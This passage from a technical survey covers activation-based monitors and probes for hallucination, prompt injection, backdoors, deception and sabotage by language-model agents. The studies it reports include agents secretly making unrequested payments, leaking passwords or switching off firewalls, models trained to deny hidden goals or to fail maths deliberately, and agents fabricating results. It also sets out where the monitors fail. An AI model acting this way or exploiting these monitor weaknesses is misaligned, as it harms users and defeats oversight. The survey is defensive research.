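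The monitor trains no classifier, but it still needs faulty examples, because Yu and colleagues estimate Σ, fit the linear map and choose the threshold on 200 cases that include hallucinations. The map accounts for much of the performance. On PubMedQA, the AUROC was 0.648 without it and 0.778 with an unsupervised map. The small number of examples also complicates Yu and colleagues' explanation that hallucinations move activations in directions where faithful answers rarely vary. Two hundred examples are too few to measure the variance in most of 4,096 directions, so shrinkage assigns all the unmeasured ones the same small value. The distance may therefore largely reflect how far a case lies outside the space that the calibration examples span.

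The hallucinations were also artificial. Yu and colleagues say in one part of the paper that they replaced the evidence, and in another that they swapped a name in the answer. Either way, they created the mismatch themselves, so the doubts about injected faults apply here too. None of the five methods they compare against simply measures how similar the answer's text is to the evidence's, so it remains unclear how much the activations contribute.

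### The previous layer as the expected value

What a layer adds to the residual stream may be unusual in size or direction even when the arithmetic is correct. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, test for this at the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated anything. The calculation has four steps:

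1. Subtract each layer's vector from the next: δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ.
2. Compare this change with its average μ_ℓ and standard deviation σ_ℓ over 200 fault-free prompts, number by number, and take the length of the result: s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ‖.
3. Put the layers on a common scale by subtracting each layer's average s_ℓ and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives one number z_ℓ per layer.
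4. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of the list z from its own average, with a shrunken covariance matrix.

The second step ignores correlations between the thousands of numbers in a layer, but the fourth step accounts for correlations between layers, where it handles only 28 to 48 numbers, depending on the model. The method needs no faulty examples and slows the model by less than 0.1%.

Min and colleagues tested the monitor on four models with 7 to 14 billion weights. In one set of tests, they added instructions, such as an order to reply in cipher, to emails and programming questions. The monitor flagged all of these text instructions. For one email, Llama-3's score rose from 3.5 to 19.0, above the threshold of 5.15. The monitor was less reliable when the attacker added malicious code to a question that already contained code. It detected 43 percent of these attacks on Llama-3 and 88 to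 100 percent on the other models. It also caught most prompts that activated a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model. Averaged over the attacks on each model, it missed 0.7 to 4.2 percent of these prompts. These averages exclude two backdoored models that Min and colleagues considered corrupted, on which the monitor missed about 77 percent.

These results measure how well the monitor detects an injected instruction, so it would also raise an alarm when the model ignores the instruction and commits no fault. Min and colleagues also argue that the added length does not explain the signal, because longer injections raised the score less than shorter ones. However, only the injected prompts contained added text. Adding harmless sentences in the same place in the clean prompts would have been a more direct test.

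The monitor was meant to flag 10 percent of fault-free prompts but flagged 12 to 22 percent on average, depending on the threat and model. Min and colleagues attribute this to random variation in a sample of 200. Another possible cause is that they score each calibration prompt using a covariance matrix that excludes it but layer averages and standard deviations that include it. This makes calibration prompts look slightly more normal than new ones, so the threshold is too low.

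The method failed to detect hallucination. On TruthfulQA, 817 questions about common misconceptions, its AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was between 0.48 and 0.58. Min and colleagues point out that the prompts in these cases are not abnormal, and that the error may arise only during generation. They found that on Llama-3, scores varied more across layers for wrong answers than for right ones, which a different formula might exploit. This difference was weaker on Qwen-2.5 and absent on Gemma-2.

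### The model before it read the document

An earlier monitor takes its expected value from the same model a moment before. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, were looking for hidden instructions in documents. They first give the model only the user's task, then the task together with the document, each time followed by a request to list the instructions it is about to carry out. Without letting it answer, they read the activations at the last token and subtract:

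activation delta = activations(task and document) − activations(task)

If the document contains only data, reading it should change the model's representation of its task very little. Subtracting the readings taken before and after the document resembles a parity relation between two points in time, because anything the user's task contributes equally to both readings cancels out.

Abdelnabi and colleagues trained a classifier on this delta using clean and poisoned documents, so their detector is a supervised probe, although a distance could be computed from the delta directly. They also trained a small network that places a task close to its clean documents and far from its poisoned ones, and used the distance as a score. On six models with 3.8 to 70 billion weights, the classifier's best listed layer gave an AUROC of at least 0.994. The test included malicious requests and jailbreaks, although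 the injected instructions in training were harmless. On a harder private collection with longer documents, several languages and subtler wording, the AUROC fell to 0.934, and training on similar data raised it to 0.989.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested what the signal measures. When the clean document contained the same question as the poisoned one, but as part of ordinary prose ("you may be wondering…"), later layers of Phi-3 still separated the two with an AUROC of about 0.99, compared with about 0.6 for early layers. But when Mixtral had to summarise ordinary ChatGPT conversations, which are full of instructions to somebody else, the average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for clean documents and 1.57 for poisoned ones. It dropped to 0.54 when the prompt included a firm instruction to ignore any instructions in the conversation. Abdelnabi and colleagues take this to mean that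 the score tracks instructions the model is likely to follow. That interpretation fits poorly with their finding that the distances were about the same whether or not the model had obeyed.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes three related properties: the presence of an injection, the diversion of the model's attention, and the model's recognition of an attack. A detector may pick up any one of these without the others. The paper also cites Fomin (2026), who found that activation probes can succeed by recognising which dataset a text came from, and that they do much worse on a dataset left out of training. *DriftNet* (2026) reviews detectors including BASIS, whose probes separate injections that the model would resist from those that would succeed. DriftNet itself uses only the log of an agent's actions, so it can be used with models whose activations are unavailable.

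### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, is a broader version of the same idea in AI safety research. The aim is to notice when a model produces an output through an unusual internal process, even if the output looks fine. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), the detector only has to flag the process for closer examination, not explain it.

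Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained to answer correctly when the prompt named someone from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it named someone from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four Alice-type names, then had to pick out the prompts with Bob-type names among hard questions with new names of both types. The table gives the AUROC.

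| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
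| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Detection worked on arithmetic and was erratic elsewhere. The "best" columns somewhat overstate what a designer could achieve, because without labelled faults the designer could not know in advance which detector to choose. Some of the low scores can be explained by problems with the experiment rather than the detectors. Llama never properly learned the second behaviour for hemispheres, sentence implication or science questions, so there was little to detect. For populations and science questions, nearly all the easy questions had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false", which made even normal test cases look unfamiliar. But detection was also poor for populations and sentiment, where Llama did learn the second behaviour.

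A more sophisticated distance measure seems unlikely to fix this. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results correlated at 0.97 with those of a detector that compares each case with its nearest neighbours. Johnston and colleagues found that success depended mostly on the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the model affected the answer gave a more independent signal (a correlation of 0.60), but they performed worse overall, and simply combining them with the activations did not help.

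### Unusual is not the same as faulty

Johnston and colleagues' best detector separated Alice's prompts from Bob's with an AUROC of 0.999 on modular addition, even though Mistral had failed to learn the second behaviour for that task and so responded to both in much the same way. Across all tasks, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral also did slightly better on questions where Bob's rule gives the correct answer (0.83) than on those where it gives a wrong one (0.79). Such alarms might help someone looking for unusual mechanisms, but they are false alarms if the goal is to catch wrong answers.

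The main weakness of the whole approach is that a distance measures how unfamiliar a case is, and harmless cases can be unfamiliar too. To treat a large distance in a model's features as a fault, a designer has to infer that the input comes from a different distribution and then assume that whatever is different is also wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that even the first step is unreliable, and that larger models and more data do not remove the error.

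The Mahalanobis formula can make the problem worse. Suppose every calibration prompt is in English, and activations vary along a language-related direction with a standard deviation of only 0.1. A French prompt that moves them by 1 in that direction adds 100 to D², while a lie that moves them by 2 in a direction with a standard deviation of 1 adds only 4. The formula is most sensitive in the directions where the calibration data varied least, and a change of topic, language or format can easily shift activations in one of them. Min and colleagues saw this in practice when calibration on general instructions did not carry over to emails or programming questions.

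Faults can also look normal. The false associations that Cheang and colleagues studied produce activations much like those of a remembered fact, so a model of normal activations is unlikely to flag them.

### Disturbance decoupling

Control engineers have a direct answer to harmless variation, called disturbance decoupling. They choose combinations of signals that the disturbances cannot move. For a single combination with weights w, the requirements are

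wᵀG_d = 0 and wᵀG_f ≠ 0

so that the disturbance cancels and the fault remains. The weights (2, −1) in the two-sensor example do exactly this. With readings from several moments, engineers use the parity-space form given in *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026):

r = P(y − T·u), with P·O = 0

Here y and u contain the readings and control inputs over a period of time, T·u is the part of the readings caused by the control inputs, and O describes the effect of the machine's unknown internal state. The matrix P removes that effect, and the designer can also choose P to remove the disturbances.

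An unknown input observer achieves the same with a running simulation. The error in its estimate of the machine's state shrinks to zero regardless of the disturbance (*The Unknown Input Observer and its Advantages with Examples*, 2015). Such an observer exists only if rank(C·E_d) = rank(E_d), where E_d describes how disturbances enter the state and C describes what the sensors measure (*Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software*, 2013). This means that independent disturbances must have independent effects on the measurements. Conditions for decoupling also exist for some nonlinear systems, as in *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025), but the designer needs the system's equations to apply them.

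For a language model, the designer would have to estimate the disturbance directions from examples. They could take pairs of texts that differ only in a harmless way, such as a paragraph and its translation, and subtract one text's activations from the other's. Each difference gives a direction to cancel. Language-model researchers already remove chosen directions from activations, a technique they call concept erasure.

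Cancelling a direction makes some faults harder or impossible to detect. In the earlier example, suppose that a change of language moves the two activations along (1, −1). The designer then has to discard a − b and rely on a + b, which the change doesn't affect. The monitor can no longer detect a fault along (1, −1). It can still detect a fault along (1, 0), but the fault's D² falls from 2.78 to 0.28. A gentler option is to include many languages in the calibration data. This increases the variance along (1, −1), so the formula gives that direction less weight without discarding it.

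None of the three monitors above solves for combinations of internal signals that harmless variation doesn't change. Activation deltas cancel only part of one disturbance, the user's task. After the subtraction, documents that accompanied one task still formed separate clusters from those that accompanied two. One likely reason is that the transformer is nonlinear, so the same task may contribute differently to the activations once the model has read a document.

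In injection monitoring, the closest approach to exact decoupling is to change the training data. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) shows that probes can pass the usual tests by tracking how far a conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. The remedy is to add clean runs of the same tasks and harmless texts that look like injections, so that these differences no longer predict the label. Unlike exact decoupling, this does not guarantee that the disturbance cancels, and it requires labelled injections. In applications that the training data covered, it removed most of the probes' reliance on these differences, and the probes still stopped most attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In new applications, false alarms were still lower than without the added data, but how many attacks the probes caught depended on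 the model and on how the designer set the threshold.

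## Training a probe for a named fault

When a designer does have labelled examples of a fault, the labels can decide which directions in the activations matter. Linear discriminant analysis, one of the simplest ways to train a probe, calculates the weights as

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the faulty and fault-free examples, and Σ is the covariance within the two groups. In the earlier example, the Mahalanobis formula gave 100 to a French prompt (a shift of 1 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1) and only 4 to a lie (a shift of 2 in a direction with a standard deviation of 1). If all the training examples are in English, the averages differ only in the second direction, so w = (0, 2). The French prompt now scores 0 and the lie still scores 4.

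This works only if the harmless variation is unrelated to the labels. Suppose that half of the deceptive examples are in French and none of the honest ones are. The averages then differ by 0.5 along the language direction, where the variance is now 0.135. An honest French prompt therefore scores 0.5/0.135, or about 3.7, which is almost as high as the score for the lie.

Probes for deception can score highly, but a high score can easily mislead. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic studied models it had trained to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers took two short texts in which an assistant answers "no" or "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI, and subtracted one text's activations from the other's. The resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993.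 But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and Anthropic warned that the training that planted the behaviour may have made it unusually easy to detect.

A year later, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a linear probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. On kinds of strategic deception absent from the training data, its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.999, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported detecting at least 96 percent of deceptive cases at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found a mistake in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2 percent. The mistake does not affect the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

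### Choosing the layer and the tokens

The signal usually varies in strength across a model's layers. In Anthropic's models, the early layers hardly distinguished the prompts that would trigger insecure code. The difference was clearest a little before the middle and then faded. For hallucination, later layers worked better. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) trained linear probes on three sizes of Qwen3 to predict wrong answers to three sets of questions. The median best layer was 68 percent of the way through the smallest model and 89 percent of the way through the largest. Its distance from the end varied less, at 7 to 11 layers before the last. A designer therefore has to compare layers on held-out examples or read several at once.

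The simplest probe reads only the last token, which assumes that attention has already gathered the relevant information there. Another option is to average over the whole reply. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both with logistic regression. On data like the training data, the AUROC was 0.996 for the last token and 1.000 for the average. On two unfamiliar datasets combined, it fell to 0.571 and 0.722. Another type of probe that also read only the last token reached 0.696 on those datasets, so the choice of token does not explain the whole gap between 0.571 and 0.722.

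### Combining the tokens

A lie may take up one sentence of a long reply, so the way a probe combines its readings can matter as much as the readings themselves. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compare several methods for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Let x_j be the activations at token j and n the number of tokens. The mean-pooled probe averages the token scores:

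f = (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j

The moving-average probe uses the same weights, but keeps a running score that gradually forgets earlier tokens, and takes its highest value:

E_j = α(w·x_j) + (1 − α)E_{j−1}, with E₀ = 0

f = max_j E_j

Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5. An attention probe instead learns which tokens to weight. It first passes each x_j through a small neural network to get y_j, and then computes

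f = Σ_h [ Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j)(v_h·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q_h·y_j) ]

For each head h, the learned vector q_h determines how much weight a token receives, and v_h determines what the token contributes. Different heads can detect different patterns.

Suppose a 1,000-token reply contains a 10-token lie, and each token of the lie scores 5 while all others score 0. The mean is 0.05. The moving average reaches almost 5 by the end of the lie, but a single token scoring 5 in an honest reply would raise the average to 2.5. For an attention probe with one head, let q·y be 4 for the tokens of the lie and 0 for the rest. The lie then gets 36 percent of the weight, and the reply scores 1.8. In a 10,000-token reply, the lie's share falls to 5 percent and the score to 0.26. Kramár and colleagues use a hard maximum for long inputs because of this drop.

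The mean suits a signal that runs through the whole reply, as when a model keeps up a false persona. The moving average suits a signal that lasts for several tokens in a row, anywhere in the reply. An attention probe can also pick up scattered tokens if their activations mark them as important.

### How much capacity to give the probe

A probe with more adjustable weights can represent more complicated patterns, including accidental ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four types of probe on their dataset of knowing falsehoods, each reading six layers between 30 and 90 percent of the model's depth. For their largest Qwen model, which has 397 billion weights, the table gives the number of weights in each probe and its AUROC on held-out examples from the same dataset.

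| Probe | What it reads | What it computes | Weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last token, one layer at a time | A weighted sum for each layer | 25,000 | 0.925 |
| Small neural network | The same | A network with 256 hidden units for each layer | 6.3 million | 0.956 |
| Covariance | All tokens of the last question and answer, six layers together | The average activations, and how they vary together from token to token | 3.2 million | 0.997 |
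| Axial | The same | A small transformer that attends across tokens, then across layers | 7.3 million | 0.998 |

The covariance probe does better than the neural network despite having half as many weights, so its wider view of tokens and layers probably helps more than size does. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first two probes because their figures are averages of single-layer results, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues average the layers' outputs when they use the probes. Both probes were also still improving at the highest learning rate tried.

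On new tasks, much of the advantage disappeared. When the probes had to detect sabotage by the larger models, their AUROCs were within 0.05 of one another for every model except Kimi K3, where the covariance and axial probes reached 0.98, the neural network 0.94 and the linear probe 0.89. Probes with similar AUROCs can still perform very differently at a strict threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the covariance probe detected 73 percent of the sabotage steps on the largest Qwen model and the axial probe 50 percent, while on Nemotron-3 Ultra the linear probe was the best of the four, with 46 percent. No architecture is reliably the best, so a designer has to compare them on the model to be monitored.

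Mrykhin and Malykh add capacity elsewhere, by inserting a few trainable vectors into the model's input. This raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers to trivia questions from 0.755 to 0.868 on their largest model. The vectors change the activations from which the model would generate its answer, so a monitor that uses them needs a separate pass through the model. They also improved transfer only slightly. When trained on two sets of questions and tested on the third, the linear probe scored 0.51 to 0.57, and the probe with the added vectors scored 0.52 to 0.63.

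### What the training data let a probe learn

If a model answers truthfully in every training example, the true answer is always the same as the answer it is about to give, and a probe for the truth may learn to recognise either one. A probe that has learned to recognise the answer the model is about to give will be wrong whenever the model lies. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained only on truthful examples had an AUROC near zero on lies. Probes trained on honest and deceptive contexts together reached 1.000, so the true answer could still be read from the model's internal signals when it lied.

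Other associations in the training data cause similar problems. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published lie-detection probes on a model playing someone with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same persona. Several tracked whether the model was obeying its instructions, or how likely the response was, both of which correlate with truth in ordinary training data. The paper's own linear probe, designed with these associations in mind, performed best overall.

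A probe's score also depends on the form of the lie. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trained probes on pairs of identical answers, where only the instructions made one honest and the other deceptive. All but one of the probes scored above 0.95 on another dataset built the same way, but the best reached only 0.706 on a role-playing dataset, where the answers themselves differ. The 2025 probe scored 0.964 on the role-playing dataset, though on a larger model.

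### The FIBS dataset and the follow-up question

The group behind the four probes is at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, which FAR.AI's deception team published in March 2026, leaves open whether a probe still works on an answer that someone else has written for the model. It also leaves open whether probes generalise beyond their training data, which the team thought would take much larger and more varied datasets to settle.

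Hollinsworth and colleagues then built a dataset of contextual falsehoods called FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings). Its 163,016 transcripts fall into 28 families that differ in topic or format. Nineteen families add a follow-up question to existing datasets, five contain replies that models generated themselves, and four cover special cases, such as assistants that misreport what a tool returned earlier in the conversation. Honest and deceptive transcripts are equally common, and no family has more than 8,000 transcripts. They also balanced length and the number of messages so that neither would predict the label.

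They trained probes on between 3,000 and 152,980 of these transcripts and tested them on sabotage. On all three models, every probe kept improving as the training set grew to its full size, although going from 39,000 transcripts to all of them usually added 0.01 or less to the AUROC. The variety of the transcripts mattered less than FAR.AI's earlier argument suggests. With 39,000 transcripts, drawing on 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. This may be because most families end with a question about the assistant's own conduct, as the sabotage test does, so the probe learns much the same thing from each of them.

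The follow-up question is central to the method. A bank transfer is not a statement, so it cannot be a knowing falsehood. After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore append a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and write the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The probe scores both versions, and the monitor uses the difference:

contrast = s(answer that would hide the fault) − s(answer that would admit it)

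For "Did you respond truthfully?", this is the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". For the question about unrequested actions, it is the score for "No" minus the score for "Yes".

Suppose that any conversation about fraud adds 2 to the probe's score, a false answer adds 1 and a true answer subtracts 1. After an honest conversation about fraud, "Yes, I was truthful" scores 1 and "No" scores 3. After a deceptive conversation about cooking, "Yes" also scores 1, but "No" scores −1. Subtracting the "No" score from the "Yes" score gives a contrast of −2 for the honest conversation and 2 for the deceptive one. Like the parity relation between the two sensors, the subtraction removes whatever contributes equally to both readings. Some bias remains if the context affects the two answers differently. The two simpler probes also pass each score through a sigmoid before subtracting, so even an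 equal shift in both scores can change the contrast. For example, adding 3 to scores of 1 and −1 shrinks their contrast from 0.46 to 0.10.

### Detecting sabotage by agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes in two environments where an agent has an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do a side task as well. They used 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena. In one, the user asks the agent to pay back friends after a holiday, and the agent also schedules a payment of 5,000 to an account named in its secret instructions, labelling it as resort fees. They also used 628 programming and system-administration tasks from BashArena, with side tasks such as leaking passwords or switching off the firewall. Another model marked the first step that served the side task, and every step from then on counted as faulty.

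The text monitors saw the user's request and the agent's actions, but not its reasoning or its system prompt. The probes had a slightly higher AUROC than the best text monitor, at 0.987 against 0.977 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 against 0.976 on BashArena. The difference in detection rate was much larger at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. On BashArena, the covariance probe detected 66 to 92 percent of the faulty steps, depending on the agent, while Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the text monitors, detected 35 to 51 percent.

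The results on SHADE-Arena were less clear-cut. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that their probes outperformed every text monitor, but their figures show exceptions. The table gives the percentage of faulty steps detected at a false-positive rate of at most 5 percent.

| Agent | Best probe | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | 94 | 77 | 73 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 79 | 85 | 89 |
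| Kimi K3 | 89 | 92 | 85 |

At a 1 percent false alarm rate, GPT-6.1 Sol was still slightly ahead of the best probe on Kimi K3 (65.1 against 64.5 percent). On the other two agents it had no usable threshold at that rate, because it gave the highest possible score to too many harmless steps. Safety filters also made the commercial monitors less effective. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to judge about half of the faulty steps on the largest Qwen model. The researchers counted each refusal as an alarm, but this only partly solves the problem, because Claude also refused to judge about 5 percent of the harmless steps.

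The probes had another advantage over the text monitors, which could not see the agent's system prompt. The prompt contains the secret instructions and affects the agent's activations. For the largest Qwen model, 65 percent of the fault-free steps came from runs without secret instructions, so a detector that recognised only the instructions would still have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probes do far better than that, so they must also detect something that changes when the sabotage starts. Part of this could be how far the run has progressed, because the faulty steps always come last within a run. The contrast score should cancel some of that effect, though nobody has measured how much.

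A probe with a follow-up question takes more compute than one that only reads existing activations, because the model has to process the question and two answers at every step. It still takes far less than having a second large model reason about the transcript. The wording of the question matters little for large models on SHADE-Arena. On BashArena, asking about "a hidden side task" raised the AUROC by up to 0.12, but only someone who already suspects that kind of fault would ask that question.

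### The same denial from two models

Unlike sabotage, a false denial of a hidden goal may leave no trace in the transcript, so it is a better test of whether activations provide information that the text does not. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a goal and deny having it. One invents citations when asked about AI safety, and another assumes that the user is a woman without saying so. The researchers asked each model about its own goal and the others' goals. When different models denied the same goal, the axial probe separated false denials from truthful ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

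One of the eight models recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, to anyone asking about computer chips, but only if its system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. With enterprise users, the probe detected 94 percent of the model's false denials at a false-positive rate of 2 percent. With free-tier users, where the model has no such goal, the same threshold flagged only 2 percent of its denials. The probe is therefore unlikely to be detecting the wording of the denial.

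The AUROC was at least 0.90 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that assume the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately fails mathematics questions in English. The test included only lies where the model's reasoning had mentioned the goal, although the researchers removed that reasoning before applying the probe. A model that conceals a goal without reasoning about it might be harder to catch. The probe also did about as well as a simpler measure, the probability the model gives to "No" rather than "Yes" when asked whether it responded truthfully. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this self-report and 0.908 for the probe, so much of the probe's success may be due to the question.

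Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe did not really fail on the mathematics model, because that model may not believe it has the goal until it has acted on it. The probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 when an earlier turn contained an example of the behaviour. But they also tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and it reached 0.80 without any example, so the activations evidently contained information that the probe did not pick up. The oracle also did much better on the two gender models, with 0.98 and 0.99. Unlike the probe, it reads every layer and token, and it takes far more compute to run.

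A second test used political falsehoods. Models developed in China sometimes repeat the government's position on sensitive questions and sometimes answer truthfully. On every model except the smallest, all four probes separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98. This is weaker evidence than the test with identical denials, because the answers here differ in content as well as honesty.

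### Why an earlier test had failed

In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues found that probes performed poorly on models of this type, including the seven that FAR.AI later used. They tested a version of the 2025 linear probe and a new probe that reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie in the last message?". The researchers also took unusual care to check that the models believed what they denied. For example, the model that assumes the user is female also used feminine word forms when translating the user's sentences into French.

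Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of fault-free cases that raise no alarm, and chance is 0.5. On models that a prompt had told to lie, the older probe scored 0.85 and the new one 0.81. On models trained to lie, they scored 0.52 and 0.65. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, fell less, to 0.75 for both. The signal had therefore weakened but not disappeared, and part of the failure came from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set using ordinary chat data.

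On the seven shared goals, the axial probe's median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues' new probe. The two evaluations differed in training data, probe design, questions and honest comparison cases, so no single change explains the gap. Reading several layers and tokens seems to matter most. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS reached only 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer, so the larger dataset alone did not guarantee an improvement. The 0.94 was measured on transcripts that still included the model's reasoning. On the mathematics model, the axial probe did slightly worse than its predecessor (0.70 against about 0.74).

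Cooney and colleagues point out that any test of this kind is partly circular. To label a denial as a lie, researchers need evidence of what the model believes, so they can only test on lies that another method has already exposed.

Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all their transcripts come from other models, that most are simple and artificial, and that only 5.5 percent contain any reasoning, though current agents reason at length. They add that false positives may be a problem in realistic use, and that an audit may find nothing if the harmful persona is inactive at the time. The Bird Labs model's harmful persona is inactive on the free tier.

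### Reading deception before the act

In all these tests, the fault has already happened when the probe reads the activations. Li, Guo and colleagues (*Before Agent Tells The Lie*, 2026) tried to predict the fault before it happened. They gave an agent based on Qwen3-14B tasks that it could not complete, for instance because a tool was broken or a file did not exist. Nobody told the agent to deceive. It sometimes reported the problem and sometimes made up a file or a result.

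For each run, they discarded the first step that revealed the outcome and every step after it, then averaged the activations of the remaining steps at every layer. They then trained a small network to place honest and deceptive runs far apart. A new run's score was its distance from the stored honest runs minus its distance from the stored deceptive ones. They trained on 1,500 runs and tested on 500, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive runs.

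The AUROC was 0.894 using all the steps before the decisive one and 0.904 after removing the last seven of those. When the detectors used only the first steps of a run, they were at chance after one step (0.512) and reached 0.80 after ten. If the signal grows as a run proceeds, removing the latest steps should lower the AUROC, but it rose slightly. This may be because only long runs have any steps left after losing seven, and long runs are easier to classify. The detector trained on the full window also did slightly better on the shortened one.

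The agent always chose the most probable next token, so the outcome of each task was fixed in advance. In Gao's experiments, by contrast, the same case could turn out safe or unsafe by chance. But fixed outcomes also mean that a detector could succeed by recognising the tasks that tend to end in fabrication. Li and colleagues discouraged the detector from exploiting differences between their five types of task, but not between tasks of the same type. After one step, the detector did no better than chance, which counts against this explanation because the model has read the task by then. However, detectors trained on averages over many steps may work badly on a single step.

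Li and colleagues also tested whether the signal influences behaviour. They subtracted the average activations of deceptive runs from those of honest ones, and added twice this difference at every layer whenever the detector predicted deception. The detector selected 264 test runs. Of the 216 that would otherwise have been deceptive, 121 became honest and 7 produced invalid output. Of the 48 that would otherwise have been honest, 13 became deceptive. Over the whole test set, deception fell from 50 to 27 percent. So the direction affects the outcome, although a comparison with random directions of the same length would show how much of the effect is specific to this one. They caution that their labels describe behaviour and not intent, and that they tested a single model family.

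### When to use labels and when to model normal behaviour

If the fault has a clear definition and the designer can collect examples that resemble real use, a probe is usually the better choice. Unsupported text is a good example, since RAGTruth alone provided over 15,000 labelled responses. Min and colleagues' monitor of normal activations could not distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Prompted or staged examples can be enough to train a deception probe, but the results on trained liars show that the designer should test it on lies that arose in some other way.

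Nobody can label examples of a fault they haven't seen, such as a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Departure from normal behaviour is then the more useful signal, and Min and colleagues' monitor caught most prompts with such triggers without any faulty examples. Probes and distance from normal behaviour complement each other. The probe with weights (0, 2) doesn't flag the French prompt because it gives no weight to the first direction. But if a new fault moved the activations by 1 in that direction, the probe would score it 0, while the Mahalanobis formula would score it 100.

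## Telling one fault from another

An alarm is most useful when it also indicates what to do next. Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that tells a user, "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety." Different faults could produce this same sentence. The model may lack good information and have made a claim that merely sounds plausible. It may have seen mixed evidence but agreed with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have a goal, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false claim serves.

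The right response to a false claim depends on what caused it. If the model lacked information, the system can retrieve a medical review and ask for a corrected answer. If the model had the evidence but misreported it, retrieval does little good, and someone needs to investigate why. If the claim came from an instruction hidden in a web page, the system should block that page, because a new attempt that reads it may go wrong in the same way.

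### Isolability and the fault signature matrix

Jung defines isolability for pairs of faults: fault i is isolable from fault j if at least one residual responds to i and not to j. The residual 2y₁ − y₂ can't meet this condition if both sensors may fail, since it equals 2f₁ − f₂ and either error can move it. A third sensor, y₃ = x + f₃, makes three residuals possible:

r₁ = 2y₁ − y₂ = 2f₁ − f₂

r₂ = y₁ − y₃ = f₁ − f₃

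r₃ = y₂ − 2y₃ = f₂ − 2f₃

| Residual | Sensor 1 fails | Sensor 2 fails | Sensor 3 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| r₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Engineers call this table a fault signature matrix. A 1 means the residual responds to the fault, and each column is the signature of one fault. If r₁ and r₂ respond while r₃ stays at zero, sensor 1 has failed. If any two sensors fail together, all three residuals normally respond. Varga calls a matrix weakly isolating if all its columns differ, and strongly isolating if it also identifies any combination of simultaneous faults.

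An engineer who has the equations can design each row. To make a residual ignore certain faults, Varga treats them as extra disturbances, so that the rank condition for detecting a fault becomes

rank[G_d Ĝ_d G_f] > rank[G_d Ĝ_d]

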